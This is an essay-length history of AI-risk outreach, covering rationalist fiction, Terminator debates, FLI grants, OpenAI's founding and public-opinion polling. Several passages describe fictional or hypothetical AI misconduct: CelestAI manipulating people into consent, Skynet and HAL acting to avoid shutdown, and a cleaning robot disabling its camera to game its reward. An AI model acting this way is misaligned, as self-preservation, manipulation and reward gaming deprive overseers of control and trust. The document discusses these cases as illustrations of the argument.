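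### Stories from inside the community

Writers who knew the argument could put it in their own fiction without needing a studio. The most widely read of them was Yudkowsky, who published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* online in instalments from 2010 to 2015. In it, Harry is raised by an adoptive father who is a scientist, and arrives at Hogwarts determined to find out by experiment how magic works. It contains hardly any AI, but readers who enjoyed Harry's reasoning could follow Yudkowsky's notes to LessWrong, and some went on to MIRI. The story was MIRI's most common source of new helpers.

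*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* was a very effective recruiting tool, and it required little from MIRI apart from Yudkowsky's time. It worked by selection, because someone who finishes a story of well over half a million words and then wants to read essays on probability is likely to have the patience for alignment research. Most readers presumably stopped at the end of the story, having learned about cognitive biases but not why a chess-playing robot would resist being shut down.

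In 2013 a LessWrong user suggested reaching those readers as well by having Harry destroy the world with an AI in the last chapter. The user argued that the story spread far better than any technical document, that people had already gone to great trouble to get others to read it, and that readers loved the characters. After everybody in the story had died, Yudkowsky could tell readers that the same thing might happen in their own world and ask for their help.

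Yudkowsky did not write that ending. It would have been memorable, but it could have felt like a trick to readers who had spent years following a story about magic, and a fictional disaster is no evidence that a real one is likely. The ending he wrote is less directly connected with AI risk. Voldemort, who has heard a prophecy that Harry will destroy the world, forces him to swear a magically binding vow not to. Voldemort has to word the vow so that Harry can't satisfy it in a disastrous way, and he adds a clause for the case where keeping it would cause the catastrophe. He is trying to write a safe rule for somebody he cannot supervise, which was also the difficulty with Asimov's laws. Only readers who knew about alignment would recognise the problem, because the scene also makes sense as a villain being careful.

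*Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), written under the name Iceman, follows the technical argument more closely than any of the films. It is fan fiction about the children's cartoon *My Little Pony*. A programmer builds an AI called CelestAI to run an online game and gives it the goal of satisfying human values "through friendship and ponies". CelestAI concludes that it can do this best if people live permanently in the game as ponies, so it offers to copy their minds into its computers. It needs their consent, so it finds out what would persuade each person, and almost everybody eventually agrees. It then converts the Earth into computing hardware and spreads to the stars, where it destroys alien life that does not fit its definition of "human".

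CelestAI, the AI in *Friendship Is Optimal*, is not hostile, does not need a body, and would behave the same way whether or not it was conscious. People have no chance of stopping it. The story has an advantage over the paperclip maximiser as an illustration because CelestAI's goal is nearly right. Its programmer did build human values into the goal, and the trouble comes from the added words "through friendship and ponies" and from the definition of "human". Some readers thought the result was a horror story and others said they would move in at once, a more useful disagreement than one about whether robots will hate us.

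Its readers, however, were mainly *My Little Pony* fans and people who had come from LessWrong. Among these stories and films, those more faithful to the argument had smaller audiences. With so few examples, that may be chance, but a plausible reason is that a studio spending many millions of dollars wants a villain with a face and an ending in which somebody wins.

### Is *The Terminator* a help?

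In a 2007 essay, long before he finished his own story, Yudkowsky complained that people who heard about advanced AI at once brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He called this the fallacy of generalising from fictional evidence. Screenwriters pick events because they make a good story, so whether AI kills everybody or people win in a film is no evidence of what would really happen. He also thought that films narrow people's imagination, because even somebody who says the future won't be like *The Terminator* has started from that film and changed a few details.

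Other advocates disliked the comparison for a more practical reason. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, said on a podcast in March 2021 that AI safety work had been harmed by stories in which robots develop "a deep loathing for humanity" and come with guns. She thought people with these stories in mind would find the whole subject ridiculous.

An Effective Altruism Forum user called skluug answered that this was bad strategy and unfair to the film. Skynet acts to protect itself, not out of hatred, and HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, turns on its crew because they are discussing whether to disconnect it, which would endanger the mission. In skluug's view, anyone who has seen *The Terminator* already understands the two steps in the case for worrying about AI: machines may become more powerful than people, and they may not share people's goals. Telling such a person that the real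 danger is nothing like the film, and then describing machines that kill everyone, will only confuse them.

The post criticises a Vox article in which Dylan Matthews argued that an AI disaster would not look like *The Terminator*. According to skluug, Matthews described Skynet as a machine people built to slaughter one another, which is not what happens in the film. He also took a warning by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano about AI systems seeking "influence" to be about persuasion, when Christiano had meant to include control of armies. Christiano's scenario was more like the film than the article suggested. A commenter who appears to be Matthews admitted under the post that he hadn't seen *The Terminator* in a while.

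skluug is right about Skynet's motive, and right that advocates sometimes rejected the comparison mainly to avoid being laughed at. The two-step summary leaves a gap, though. A filmgoer who accepts it still doesn't know why a machine's goals would differ from its makers', and the film's answer is that it woke up. That person would probably support keeping AI away from nuclear weapons and banning conscious machines, and would see no need to worry about a company training a very capable office assistant.

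skluug also borrowed an example from the philosopher Toby Ord, who had described how two films about asteroids and comets, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, came out while American politicians were deciding whether to pay for a search for dangerous asteroids. The search got its money and kept the support of both parties. Films may have helped, but a comet had really hit Jupiter a few years earlier, and astronomers had photographs of it. Ord himself doubted that other risks could repeat this success. Asteroids are also much easier to explain, because nobody leaves the cinema with a wrong idea of why a large rock is dangerous.

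None of this answers Yudkowsky's 2007 point about evidence. skluug ended by claiming that people write stories about AI turning on humanity because AI might really do so, but people also write stories about zombies. Still, the two positions are compatible, because a person can use *The Terminator* to explain the worry and then give reasons for it that don't depend on the film.

### Measuring the effect of fiction

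Both sides of that argument assume that films change what people think. The best-known test of this assumption was an experiment about autonomous weapons. Campaigners for a ban on these weapons talked about "killer robots", and their opponents accused them of using science fiction to scare people. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, published their experiment in 2018 and described it for the politics website Good Authority.

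Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots, and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so that they would have killer robots in mind when asked about the weapons, and the other half answered them afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether people answered differently when the question called the weapons "killer robots".

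Neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons than other people, and their opposition was stronger if they had just answered questions about films. Young and Carpenter found this only among the most dedicated fans. When they asked people to explain their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. On the blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter reported that the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" did not affect support for a ban either, though it did seem to affect press coverage. She concluded that campaigners were drawing on a fear that people already had.

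This is useful evidence about slogans but weaker evidence about films. With 500 people in each half, the margin of error on a difference between them is about 6 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. More importantly, everybody in both halves had grown up in a country where *The Terminator* was famous. Young and Carpenter could vary only whether people had been thinking about films in the previous few minutes, so their experiment could not show whether forty years of killer robots on screen had made all Americans more afraid.

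The result for fans is hard to interpret too. Perhaps films made them wary of armed robots, or perhaps people who are wary of technology enjoy films that fit their views. The effect of the question order is better evidence, because respondents were randomly assigned an order, but few of them were dedicated fans. If one in ten was, about 50 fans got each version, and the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 20 points. Other researchers have found that watching science fiction predicts attitudes to AI, gene editing and biotechnology, but those surveys also leave cause and effect unclear.

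To measure a film's effect, one group of psychologists assigned people to watch either a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a leading role or a different film, and questioned them twice. The people who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of what humanoid robots are, and people with a clearer idea tended to feel that such robots were more relevant to them. A single film can therefore shape how people think about a new technology, at least for a while, even if it doesn't frighten them. But the experiment was about humanoid robots, so it didn't test whether a film can teach people to fear a program that has no body.

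The same method would work for documentaries, which have a great advantage over *The Terminator* because the people in them can explain their reasons. In *The AI Doc* (2026), the film-maker Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, asks researchers and the heads of AI companies what AI will do to the world his child grows up in. To find out what audiences learn from a film like this, researchers would need to pick at random who sees it, then ask both those who saw it and those who didn't whether a machine has to be conscious or hate people to be dangerous. Ticket sales and view counts can't show this, and neither can a survey of people leaving the cinema, because most of them chose to come.

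## What followed from the publicity?

Admirers of the 2014 and 2015 warnings credit them with starting a research field, and critics blame them for a race to build AGI. Research funding is the easiest effect to trace, because grants have dates, amounts and named recipients. Changes in public opinion are the hardest to trace, because Monmouth did not repeat its poll questions until after ChatGPT came out.

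### Thirty-seven grants

On 1 July 2015, FLI named 37 research teams to share about $7 million over up to three years. In *And the winners are…*, Tegmark (2015) wrote that reviewers had read almost 300 proposals, so about one in eight succeeded. Most of the money came from the $10 million that Musk had given in January. The rest came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had grown out of GiveWell. The people running it included Karnofsky, who had refused to recommend the Singularity Institute three years earlier.

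Bostrom received $1.5 million for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre, which left about $5.5 million for the other 36 teams. That is roughly $150,000 each, or $50,000 a year, which might pay for a graduate student. Together, the grants were still large for this field. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million a year each, so the new grants provided slightly more per year than the two budgets combined.

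The recipients included people with much more standing than MIRI. Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* names Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI; Francesca Rossi, then president of IJCAI; and Manuela Veloso, a past president of AAAI, who wanted AI systems to explain their decisions to people. Dietterich planned to study "unknown unknowns", things a system's designers had not anticipated. His system would estimate how much it didn't know, rule out actions that might be unsafe, then choose the best remaining action. If it was still unsure, it would ask a person.

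Owain Evans wanted to improve programs that infer what people want from what they do. Such programs usually assume that people plan perfectly. If a man puts off seeing his dentist for a year, a program with this assumption will infer that he doesn't care about his teeth. Evans proposed to include procrastination and other human weaknesses in the program's model of people, so that it could distinguish a bad habit from a preference.

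Both projects would be useful for an ordinary household robot, and neither required believing in superintelligence. Other teams studied autonomous weapons and the economic effects of AI. MIRI's Benja Fallenstein received a grant to work on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values, but that was one of 37 projects. The grants therefore funded a good deal of research related to the argument for existential risk, and much less on extinction itself. Dietterich, after all, thought the risks of losing control were very small.

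FLI says that Musk decided to give the money when he saw how many leading researchers had signed the January letter. FLI had an interest in crediting the letter, and Musk had been worried since at least the previous summer. But he quoted the researchers when he announced the gift, and he seems unlikely to have funded a research programme that no researchers wanted. The gift is the clearest case of outreach having an effect. The headlines had little to do with it, though, since FLI had barred the press from its conference and left extinction out of its letter.

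Machine learning researchers began to treat safety as a normal topic in 2016. That June, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Two of them, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, were on FLI's list of recommended grants. The paper's main example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer, or switch off its own camera so that it sees no mess. The robot is very similar to Russell's vacuum cleaner, but the paper called such failures "accidents" and hardly mentioned superintelligence. A leading machine learning conference held its first workshop on AI safety the same year.

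It is less certain how much of this came from the publicity. FLI's grants paid some of the people involved, and the letter had made the subject less embarrassing. But Google and OpenAI could pay their own researchers, and by 2016 deep learning was good enough that a robot gaming its reward was a practical problem. Some of this work would probably have happened a few years later without the letter.

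### Why Musk and Altman founded OpenAI

OpenAI announced its formation as a non-profit research company on 11 December 2015, with Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. OpenAI (2015) reported that its funders, who included Peter Thiel, had committed $1 billion. The company expected human-level AI to arrive but could not predict when, and it thought the possible damage was as hard to imagine as the benefits. It wanted there to be a leading laboratory that would put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest".

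FLI published the announcement on its own site the same day, in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015). In that version, OpenAI wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The text now on OpenAI's site reads "as possible", without "safely".

The founders' private emails are better evidence of their motives, because the founders wrote them at the time and did not expect the public to read them. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails released through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. On 25 May 2015, Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a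 "Manhattan Project for AI".

A month later Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". He had read Bostrom and seems to have believed the argument, since he had written on his blog earlier that year that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

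His conclusion depends on two further assumptions, that his laboratory would be safer than Google's and that a second serious competitor would not leave everybody less time to solve the safety problem. The emails from 2015 contain a lot about salaries and governance but very little about the second assumption, though the founders may have discussed it in person.

Musk gave a more personal explanation in court in April 2026. He testified that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life (Roytburg 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). In the longer version in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and answered, "An open-source non-profit."

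Musk gave this testimony eleven years after the quarrel, while suing OpenAI for abandoning its non-profit purpose. It does not fit well with an email he wrote in November 2015, which OpenAI published. In it he said that the planned structure did not seem optimal and that an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit was "probably better". The trial did not settle whose account was right. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026), the jury found that he had sued too late.

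Fear of Google itself is well documented. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported pre-trial evidence that Musk and Altman had agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely than the companies run by Page, Sergey Brin and Mark Zuckerberg. In February 2016 Musk told his colleagues that DeepMind, which Google owned, was causing him "extreme mental stress". In a later email, listed in The Tech Emails Files, Ilya Sutskever told Musk that he and others shared Musk's concern that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, could "create an AGI dictatorship".

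This fear differs from the one in Bostrom's book. A dictator with an AGI is dangerous because the machine does what he wants, whereas Bostrom's programmers mean well but build a machine that makes paperclips because they specified its goal badly. Distributing AI widely is a sensible response to a possible dictator, but it doesn't fix a badly specified goal, and it gives more people the chance to make that mistake.

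Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) made this objection within a week of the launch. It described a world in which atomic bombs were easy to build at home, but a mistake in building one usually blew up half the planet. To prevent any one country from monopolising the bomb, the authorities sent instructions to every household, and both hemispheres were destroyed within a week.

An unnamed correspondent sent Musk the essay on 2 January 2016 and warned him that openness might increase the risk. Musk forwarded it to his co-founders. Sutskever replied that the essay assumed machine intelligence would rise very suddenly and safe AI would be harder to build than unsafe AI. He agreed that publishing everything would then help somebody unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share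 the science". But he wrote that sharing was still the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk wrote back to agree.

OpenAI had told the public three weeks earlier that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. It did not say this might be temporary, although Greg Brockman, another founder, later told a *Wired* fact-checker that giving away research might not always be best.

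### Did the warnings start a race?

Altman has made the boldest claim that warnings about AI risk sped up AI development. In a tweet of 3 February 2023, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, he wrote that Yudkowsky had probably "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few people took the subject seriously, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was teasing one of his harshest critics, so he may have exaggerated. But *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) gives a similar history, in which Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's founders, helped DeepMind make contact with Thiel, and influenced Thiel's early investments in AI.

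According to Windows Central, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said in 2025 that Hassabis had planned to reach AGI first and use the lead to make it safe. Kokotajlo said Musk, Altman and Sutskever didn't trust Hassabis with that much power, so they founded OpenAI, which ruined the plan. Some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic. In this account, both companies were founded by people who took the danger seriously and distrusted whoever was ahead.

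The emails support part of this. Concern about the risk gave OpenAI a recruiting advantage over richer companies. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind would make large counter-offers to everyone he had hired. He reported that his recruits were unworried, because DeepMind did not have "'do the right thing' on their side". Facebook had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba, a founding researcher, about $1.25 million a year. OpenAI first offered its founding team $175,000 each and raised this by $100,000 the day after the launch. Some also received stock, but a purely commercial start-up would have struggled to hire people on these terms.

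Most of what a race needed was in place without OpenAI, and Zaremba's offer is evidence for this too. LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, did not share OpenAI's fears. If Facebook would pay that much for one young researcher, companies were already competing hard for talent without any fear of extinction. Google had bought DeepMind in January 2014, before Hawking's first article, and in 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design on which ChatGPT is based.

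The dates also limit how much newspaper coverage can have contributed to the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI. DeepMind's founders met Thiel through the Singularity Institute's circle, years before Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". OpenAI was founded after the coverage, but Musk and Altman had read Bostrom and talked to people who worried about AI, so neither needed newspapers to learn about the risk. Musk spoke to the press about AI and co-founded OpenAI for much the same reason, so it would be a mistake to treat his remarks as the cause of its founding.

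Publicity may have made the project easier. Altman told Musk that his public support would be "really helpful for recruiting", and Musk wanted the launch announcement to make the public "root for us to succeed". Musk also insisted on announcing $1 billion, because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever other donors did not, and had given at least $38 million by the time he left in 2018.

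Once the argument for AI risk reached a few rich and ambitious people, it most plausibly changed who led the race to build very capable AI, and perhaps brought that race forward by a few years. Large companies would almost certainly have tried to build such AI anyway. Some people in the field think it is better for worried people to lead than indifferent ones, and they may be right, but a worried leader still has to stay ahead of competitors.

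This partly vindicates the LessWrong user who warned in 2017 that publicity could start an arms race, although that user was thinking of governments. Private founders reacted to the danger by building AGI while the public still mostly associated the subject with *The Terminator*, so keeping the public uninformed would not have stopped them. The 2015 letter had asked only for research, but by July 2026 the pace of development worried many people inside the companies, and more than 1,100 employees of AI firms signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" at its launch.

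### The backlash

In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, including Musk and Hawking. The award is named after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. ITIF argued that frightening talk would hold back useful research, but there is no sign that it deterred investors. Musk was also an odd choice, since he had helped to launch an AI laboratory the month before.

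Mark Zuckerberg was blunter, and in April 2016 a *New York Times* researcher asked Musk's office to respond to several of his remarks. Zuckerberg had called Musk's fears "hysterical", described the danger as much less likely than widespread disease or violence, and told developers to "choose hope over fear". He also thought machines would always be subservient "unless we really mess something up". He conceded more with that condition than he seems to have intended, because Bostrom's argument is about how people might mess something up without noticing.

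Other critics accepted that AI was dangerous but thought the famous speakers were warning about the wrong danger. In June 2016 the researcher Kate Crawford wrote in the *New York Times* that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, for whom a machine that outcompetes humanity might well be the biggest threat. AI was already harming other people. For example, software that courts used to predict reoffending wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white ones. Crawford feared that talk of a distant apocalypse would distract from these harms.

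Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested that fear in three experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, some about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and some about AI's benefits. The researchers then asked them how concerned they were about various risks. If attention were a fixed quantity, people who had just read about catastrophe should have cared less about bias.

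Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. In every group, people worried more about the immediate harms. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the complaint that warnings about catastrophe distract people from immediate harms, since Hoes and Gilardi used large samples and registered their plans in advance.

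The experiment doesn't settle the matter for institutions. A reader can worry about two things at once, but a committee has limited time, and a foundation can't spend the same $7 million on two subjects. FLI's grants are mild evidence against a conflict, because several funded work on present or near-term problems that might otherwise have had less money. Nobody has done a comparable experiment on legislators or funders.

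### Opinion after ChatGPT

The experiments also confirm that a headline can raise concern about catastrophe, at least for a few minutes. The best data on whether the headlines of 2014 and 2015 had a lasting effect on the public come from the Monmouth University Poll, which repeated its 2015 questions in a survey of 805 American adults between 26 and 30 January 2023.

Between 2015 and 2023, the share of respondents who were very or somewhat worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race rose from 44% to 55%. The share who were very worried rose from 16% to 25%, and the share who had heard a lot about recent AI developments rose from 12% to 35%. The margins of error were 3.1 points in 2015 and 5.7 in 2023, so the margin for the change in worry is √(3.1² + 5.7²), or about 6.5 points. The 11-point rise is therefore probably real, though it could be as small as 4 points or as large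 as 18.

It is natural to suppose that people became more worried because they had heard more. The 2015 figures make it possible to check this. Suppose that people who had heard a lot, a little or nothing were each as likely to be worried as in 2015, and that only the sizes of the three groups had changed, to 35%, 52% and 13%. Total worry in 2023 would then have been

0.35 × 44% + 0.52 × 42% + 0.13 × 47% ≈ 43%,

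slightly less than in 2015. The actual figure was 12 points higher, so worry must have grown within the groups. Monmouth again found it at similar levels among people who had followed AI closely and people who had not.

The same pattern is clearer when the results are split by age. Awareness rose most among adults under 35. The share of them who had heard a lot about AI rose from 12% to 45%, but the share who were worried rose only from 42% to 46%. In the oldest group, worry rose from 49% to 61%. The figures for under-35s are rough, because the second poll included only about 225 of them.

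ChatGPT makes it impossible to credit the rise to earlier outreach. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, two months before the poll, and 60% of respondents had already heard of such products. Monmouth asked nothing in the eight years between. Worry could have reached 55% in 2016 and stayed there, crept up year by year, or jumped in the last eight weeks, and the two polls would look exactly the same. (If the warnings did help to bring OpenAI into being, they may have changed public opinion after all, by way of a product.)

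The questionnaire had also changed. Before the question on extinction, Monmouth now asked about ChatGPT, students cheating, and news articles written by AI, which 78% thought a bad thing. The three general questions before these additions got almost the same answers as in 2015. For example, 41% expected AI to do more harm than good, compared with 42% in 2015. The new questions may therefore have made people gloomier by the time they reached the one on extinction. But Monmouth also asked about robot nurses and AI in nuclear power plants after the new questions, and people were no more hostile to those than in 2015.

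Poll results varied greatly with the wording of the question. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults online in April 2023 and compared its results with a recent YouGov poll, in which 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities thought people could take "concerned" to mean that extinction was likely, that it would be terrible, or that they worried about it in daily life, so it asked about these separately. It found that 28% worried a fair amount or more in daily life about AI's negative effects of any kind, and 22% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years. When asked to choose the most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

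The same poll found that 67% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people. Most of them therefore expected superhuman machines without expecting extinction, as many Americans had in 2014. Rethink Priorities also found that 48% expected AI to do more good than harm, while 31% expected more harm than good. In Monmouth's earlier poll, only 9% expected more good. One likely reason for the difference is that Monmouth described AI as computers "able to think for themselves", which may remind people of films.

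In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a campaigning group, conducted that year's widest survey, of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity, while 60% were concerned about its effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Respondents nevertheless ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. The paper also reports that concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60% in various polls since 2023.

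| Poll | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, spring 2015 | Worry that AI could threaten humanity's existence | 44% |
| Monmouth University Poll, January 2023 | The same | 55% |
| YouGov, spring 2023 | Concern that AI might end the human race | 46% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Daily worry about AI's negative effects | 28% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Extinction from AI at least moderately likely in 50 years | 22% |
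| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | AI as the likeliest cause of extinction | 4% |
| Polls cited by Trippenbach and colleagues, 2023 to 2025 | Concern about loss of control | About 60% |

Only the first two rows show a change over time, and that series may end there, because Monmouth University announced in 2025 that it was closing its polling institute. The other rows differ in wording, method and sometimes country, so the drop in the figures in the spring of 2023 and the later rise don't show that fear collapsed and then recovered.

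People's behaviour has changed less than their answers to pollsters. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letters and summits of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when news outlets reported that a teenager had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. This fits the older explanation that the public was silent about AI because there had been no accident to react to. Parents could imagine such a death in their own family, and it moved them more than warnings about humanity as a whole.

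### Which messages move people?

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to do something such as sign a petition. Each participant saw each message three or four times, alongside different messages, which allows a fairly precise ranking.

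Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay most attention to things that could happen to them. It concludes that campaigners should talk about jobs and children to build support for laws that would also reduce existential risk.

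The ranking is useful to a campaigner who can use only one message. It can't show that messages about extinction don't work, because a forced ranking always puts something last, even if all 18 messages would have moved people. The test didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind or signed anything. Three messages are also a small sample of a whole theme. A single odd sentence about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and the same could have happened to existential risk. The proposed psychological causes may be right, but this survey did not test them.

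The strategy has drawbacks too. Someone who joins a campaign to protect jobs has a reason to support some limits on AI, but may lose interest once the government offers retraining. They have also learned nothing about why a system that does its job well could be dangerous.

Noah Wilson, an advocate of more outreach, gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts explaining the risk from AI, which took about three minutes to read, and asked how their views had changed. Seventy-nine per cent said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 21% said they were much more concerned. Wilson concluded that outreach is highly tractable.

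That claim is too strong. The survey had no control group that read about something else, and people who have just read a warning can guess what answer the survey's writer hopes for. Twenty of the 100 respondents were his own friends and relatives. He also measured concern straight after the reading, so nobody knows whether it lasted until the next day. The results support only the weaker conclusion that the texts didn't put people off.

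The texts differed in how much concern they raised, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. A story about people gradually losing control raised concern the most, with an average score of 1.88. The text on literal goals and instrumental convergence, which contained the actual argument, raised it the least, with 1.24. Yet Wilson had found in conversation that one of the most common objections was that a machine has no desires and so would never turn on anybody, and that a brief account of instrumental goals often answered it. Both findings could be true, since a reader may find the argument less frightening than a story and still be better able to explain the danger afterwards. Wilson, like the other researchers, asked people only how they felt and did not test whether they could explain the danger.
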